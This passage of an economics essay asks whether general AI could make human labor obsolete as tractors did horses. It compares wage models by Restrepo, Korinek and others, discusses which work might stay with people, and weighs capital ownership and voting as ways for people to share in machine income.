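Whether the farmer keeps the horse depends on what those 10 ton-miles earn. At 6 cents each, they earn 60 cents a day, which covers the 50 cents it costs to feed and house the horse. If more tractors compete for the work and the rate drops to 4 cents, the horse earns 40 cents and the farmer loses 10 cents a day. The horse can still do the same work and still has its comparative advantage, but the farmer is better off without it. Comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but it doesn't guarantee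 a minimum value for that task.

Leontief argued that wage cuts only delay the replacement of workers, and this argument depends on the same cost of upkeep. In the 1983 chapter, reprinted by Fabius Maximus, he compared wage cuts to smaller rations of oats for horses and called the limits on human rations "narrow" and "very sensitive indeed".

Cheaper goods could help workers by lowering the cost of living as the value of their work falls. The hope in Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety*, a reply to Mokyr and colleagues, is that machines will cut the price of goods faster than they cut the value of the typical worker's labor. Horses also became cheaper to feed, as the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. But farmers also had to pay for shelter and veterinary care and spend their own time on the animals, and those costs probably fell much less. AI might lower the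 price of a wider range of necessities than the tractor did, so what happened to horses does not show whether prices or the value of labor would fall faster for people.

Unlike people, horses also have owners who decide how many to keep, and this difference changes what the argument proves. When horses no longer covered the cost of keeping them, owners kept fewer, often gradually. In 1940 about 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from American farms, and federally inspected slaughterhouses took only 6 percent of them. Presumably most of the others grew old and nobody bred replacements.

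Society bears the cost of keeping people alive whether or not they work, so anything useful they produce is a gain, even if it is worth less than their food and rent. This makes Mokyr and colleagues' argument about useful tasks more convincing for people than it would be for horses, but it does not show that the tasks would pay enough to live on. An employer may not offer the work at all if it needs tools, space and supervision that would earn more when used with machines.

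## Wages, ownership and votes if AI can do most work

Most standard replies to Leontief assume there is work that machines cannot do. General AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all economically valuable tasks at least as well as people, would undermine that assumption. Whether it would prove him right depends first on what happens to wages, and then on who owns the machines and who can vote for a share of the income they produce.

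### Why general AI would differ from earlier machines

Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left the rest of the job to people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the calculator, which does arithmetic but needs a person who knows what to calculate. AI systems increasingly do the arithmetic and also work out what to calculate.

The shift to general AI matters most for jobs that do not exist yet. Economic growth has always created work that nobody foresaw, and people got that work because no machine could do it. A general AI could do new kinds of work as soon as they appeared.

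Businesses are still far from that point. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a September 2026 working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 AI affected tasks making up 14 percent of US work, and that people used it about a tenth of the time those tasks came up. Multiplying the two gives 1.4 percent of all work. They consider the 14 percent conservative, partly because it relies on data from late 2025. But people already delegate whole tasks to AI in about half of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and about three quarters of the requests that reach the model through other software.

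### A small model of wages

In the comments under *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, Tim H sketches a model in which people and automatic machines compete for the same capital. Total output is

*Y* = *A*ₕ*L*ᵃ*K*ₕ¹⁻ᵃ + *A*ᵣ*K*ᵣ

The first term is what people produce. *L* is the number of workers, *K*ₕ is their equipment, *A*ₕ is the productivity of the two together, and *a* is labor's share of the income from this kind of production, traditionally about two thirds. The second term is what full automation produces, where *K*ᵣ is the capital that works without people and *A*ᵣ is its productivity.

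Owners put their capital wherever it earns more, so as full automation improves, they move it out of human workplaces until the equipment that remains there earns as much as capital in full automation. Each worker then has less equipment and produces less with it, unless *A*ₕ grows fast enough to compensate. The wage grows at 1/*a* times the growth rate of *A*ₕ, minus (1 − *a*)/*a* times the growth rate of *A*ᵣ. If *a* is two thirds, those multipliers are 1.5 and 0.5.

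- If *A*ₕ grows by 2 percent a year and *A*ᵣ by 10 percent, wages fall by 2 percent a year and halve in about 35 years.
- If *A*ₕ grows by 5 percent and *A*ᵣ by 10 percent, wages rise by 2.5 percent a year.

Wages hold steady when *A*ₕ grows a third as fast as *A*ᵣ. In both examples, though, automated output grows by at least 10 percent a year as long as the economy's capital doesn't shrink, so the labor share falls toward zero. Leontief could therefore be right that labor will stop being the main factor of production, even if pay keeps rising.

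The model makes strong assumptions. People and machines produce the same product, so there is nothing customers want only from people. Everyone has a job at whatever wage the market sets, and capital moves freely between the two uses. In the model, extra saving doesn't help workers, because all the new capital goes into automation, where returns never diminish.

*A*ₕ may not grow. Tim H guesses that its equivalent for horses was roughly fixed between 1910 and 1960, and another commenter suggests that it may have fallen, since towns rebuilt their roads for cars and removed the places to tie up a horse. The same commenter thinks office workers could have a similar problem, because someone whose job is mainly talking to colleagues will find it harder to keep up once 99 percent of them are AIs.

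### When wages rise and when they collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) order human tasks by complexity and assume that automation advances from the simplest upward. If tasks can be arbitrarily complex, and enough of them are very complex, people always have work and wages may rise forever. If the complexity of human tasks has a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier, when automation frees workers faster than the economy accumulates capital for them to use.

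Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Several years of rising pay would therefore be weak evidence against Leontief's warning.

Restrepo (2025) is less gloomy about wages in *We Won't be Missed*. He assumes that computers can learn to do every kind of work given enough computing power ("compute"), and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as with energy, food and science. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, is supplementary. In his model, computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them.

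A worker's labor is then worth the compute it saves. Suppose replacing a nurse takes $30 of compute an hour. No hospital would pay the nurse more than $30 an hour, but the nurse can still earn close to that, because compute has other valuable uses. The cap also applies to supplementary work that stays entirely with people, since employers would automate it if wages rose too high. In Restrepo's basic model, wages settle at a fixed level while output grows with compute, so the labor share falls to zero. If AI also does science, his formula implies that better technology raises the value of both labor and compute, so wages would keep growing, but more slowly than output.

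Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. They could withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so in a competitive market they must earn at least that much. The proof covers total wages, so particular occupations can still lose heavily. The proof also fails, as he acknowledges, if workers need another scarce resource that the AI economy also uses, as horses needed land. In Tim H's model workers need equipment, which is the main reason it allows wages to fall when Restrepo's does not.

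In *Discussion* (2025), a published reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian call the benefits to workers "much less assured". They point out that Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no automation, while actual workers would start from today's partly automated one. They also note that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

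The long run Restrepo describes may be far off. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹. On those figures, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the computing power of all the computers. The comparison is crude, because a program may need far less computation than a brain to do the same job.

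Wages during the transition depend on what slows automation. If compute is scarce, automation spreads gradually and total wages rise. If compute is plentiful and the delay comes from working out how to automate each task, workers can suddenly lose a large part of their pay when someone succeeds.

#### Rising pay with a shrinking labor share

Several models allow wages to rise while the labor share falls. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the effect of AI on both depends on the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI, which measures how readily firms switch between them when their relative price changes. More AI lowers the labor share if this elasticity is above 1, but it lowers wages only if the elasticity is above 1/α, where α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital such as buildings. If α is a third, for example, workers get higher pay but a smaller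 share of output when the elasticity is between 1 and 3. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that labor income can persist even as the fraction of tasks that need people approaches zero, if AI makes the remaining workers productive enough or the economy accumulates capital quickly enough.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling labor share contributed about 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because the technology behind it raised output enough to more than offset labor's smaller share. The estimate assumes competitive markets. If firms' market power caused the decline, they would expect it to lower wages. The result also does not extend to general AI. In their model, with a given amount of capital per worker, a labor share of zero means a wage of zero, so at some point a further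 decline must reduce pay.

Korinek and colleagues quantify three scenarios for 2030 but do not assign them probabilities. They give changes in output and wages relative to an economy without AI.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output (GDP) | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in managerial, professional, sales and office jobs | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
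| Wage in all other jobs | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. Labor's total income is about the same as it would have been without AI, and owners of capital receive nearly all of the gain. The average wage in this scenario ends up 9 percent lower than without AI if capital is hard to add, but 30 percent higher if investors supply any amount at the usual return. More capital helps workers here, unlike in Tim H's model, because machines and people do different tasks and the economy needs both.

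The large raise projected for electricians and builders calls for some caution because Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. In their model, displaced office workers can move into manual jobs, but capable robots might eliminate those jobs too.

### Work that might stay with people

Brynjolfsson and McAfee's best argument for continued employment was that people want some services from other people. Thompson and colleagues add that no amount of compute could replace athletes, because fans watch sport for human struggle and achievement.

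Restrepo doubts that this preference is as strong as it seems. He imagines an AI therapist that is as skilled as the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks whether many people would still insist on a human one. He also asks whether parents would refuse better medical care for a sick child because it lacked "the human touch".

His examples are persuasive for medicine, where patients mostly want to get well, but much less so for sport. Keeping the jobs, however, would not be enough to keep wages growing. Restrepo expects people to keep working in hospitality and live performance, with their pay capped at what it would cost to automate the work. Pay could keep up with the economy only if no amount of compute could replace the human workers and customers kept paying more for them as they grew richer. That is plausible for star athletes but for few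 other workers.

Physical work may last longer. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that movement and perception are harder for computers than reasoning to Restrepo's framework. If people still have to do some essential physical tasks, labor can keep a positive share of income even when computing power grows without limit. However, this result follows almost directly from the assumption that people will still be needed for those tasks. Restrepo assumes instead that computers will be able to run whatever machines a job requires, so the two results differ mainly because they rely on different forecasts about robots.

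Cost could also delay automation for a long time. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of tasks that computer vision could already do. It estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automating fell by half every year. They also warn that chips are improving more slowly, with the annual gain in microprocessor performance per dollar dropping from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013. Better algorithms can make up for this slowdown. By one estimate, they improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have. Tractors spread slowly but still replaced horses, and slow adoption of AI would likewise give workers time to adjust without changing where wages end up.

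### Owning the machines

In 2015, Brynjolfsson and McAfee objected that people, unlike horses, can own capital. Individuals own all the shares in firms, directly or through vehicles such as retirement funds, so the income from robots goes to some people. They suggested spreading this income through a "robot dividend", modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state pays part of its oil revenue into the fund and gives every eligible resident a yearly dividend. The 2014 dividend was $1,884, or $157 a month, which is far too little to live on. They added that people can vote for such policies, as Alaskans did by two to one when they approved the fund, and can revolt if governments ignore them.

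None of this shows that labor will keep its value. Brynjolfsson and McAfee accept "a real possibility" that human labor will become less relevant, as horse labor did, and they call for discussing how to organize "a labor-light economy". They object that people could still live well in such an economy.

They also write that Leontief missed important differences between people and horses. Leontief had named one of them, the vote, 36 years earlier in his 1979 article, and he named it again in an April 1983 newsletter. He wrote that farmers could get rid of their horses without causing a political problem, "since horses don't vote". He expected labor to lose value anyway, and hoped that voters would secure the remedies he proposed.

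Leontief also considered ownership, using the Iowa farm as his example. In the early 1930s the family worked 75 or 80 hours a week with a team of horses, and most of their income was in effect wages for their own labor. By 1982 machines did most of the work. The family's labor earned about the same, or perhaps less, but they lived much better and could take a real vacation because they owned the machines and received the income from them.

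In Tim H's model, too, a worker who owns enough equipment cannot lose from automation, because they can keep working with it as before or rent it out if full automation pays more. Their wages may fall, but their income from the equipment rises by at least as much.

Most farm families did not end up like the one in the Iowa example. About nine in ten of the family's neighbors left farming over those fifty years. They received no income from the tractors that replaced them and had to find other jobs. General AI might make finding another job much harder.

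Most workers today are more like the neighbors than the family. Brynjolfsson and McAfee acknowledge this, citing the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of the population has generally owned little more than 5 percent of total wealth in every known society. They also cite a Credit Suisse estimate that the richest 1 percent held 48 percent of the world's wealth in 2014. If ownership stays this unequal, most people will get a substantial share of machine income only if governments redistribute it, so the argument about capital depends on the one about votes.

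### Voting for a share

Kulveit and colleagues think that votes may have much less influence once the economy no longer needs labor. States have depended on their citizens to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to do either. The closest existing examples are states funded by oil revenue, where rulers can do without broad taxation and keep the army and the elite loyal by distributing money.

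Revolt would also become harder. Governments have to worry that soldiers and police might refuse orders. Automated security forces would remove that worry, and better surveillance could let a government stop protests before they grew.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that if redistribution leaves most people living on state payments, a state that once depended on their taxes will gain economic power over them. Thompson and colleagues worry more about the owners, whose wealth could give them overwhelming political power.

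These arguments describe incentives, which do not settle what governments will do. Autor and Kausik also see political dangers in unequal ownership, but they cite Norway as a counterexample. It is a democracy that invests its oil profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. Retired people are another counterexample, since they do little paid work but vote in large numbers and receive generous pensions from democratic governments. Neither example is decisive, because Norway still depends on its workers and most working people expect to retire.

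*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the more general criticism that scenarios like Kulveit and colleagues' assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose influence. Progress might be interrupted, because data centers and chip factories need functioning courts, power grids and international trade, and voters could restrict AI while they still can.

Voters therefore have a strong reason to secure their share early. In the extreme scenario for 2030, Korinek and colleagues calculate that it would take transfers of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined, to keep cognitive workers' total income where it would have been without AI. The economy could afford this, because everyone else would still be more than 20 percent better off. But no country has made transfers on that scale in response to technological change, and labor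 still earns 45 percent of national income in this scenario. After general AI, workers would have to ask for much larger transfers when employers and governments had far less need for workers.
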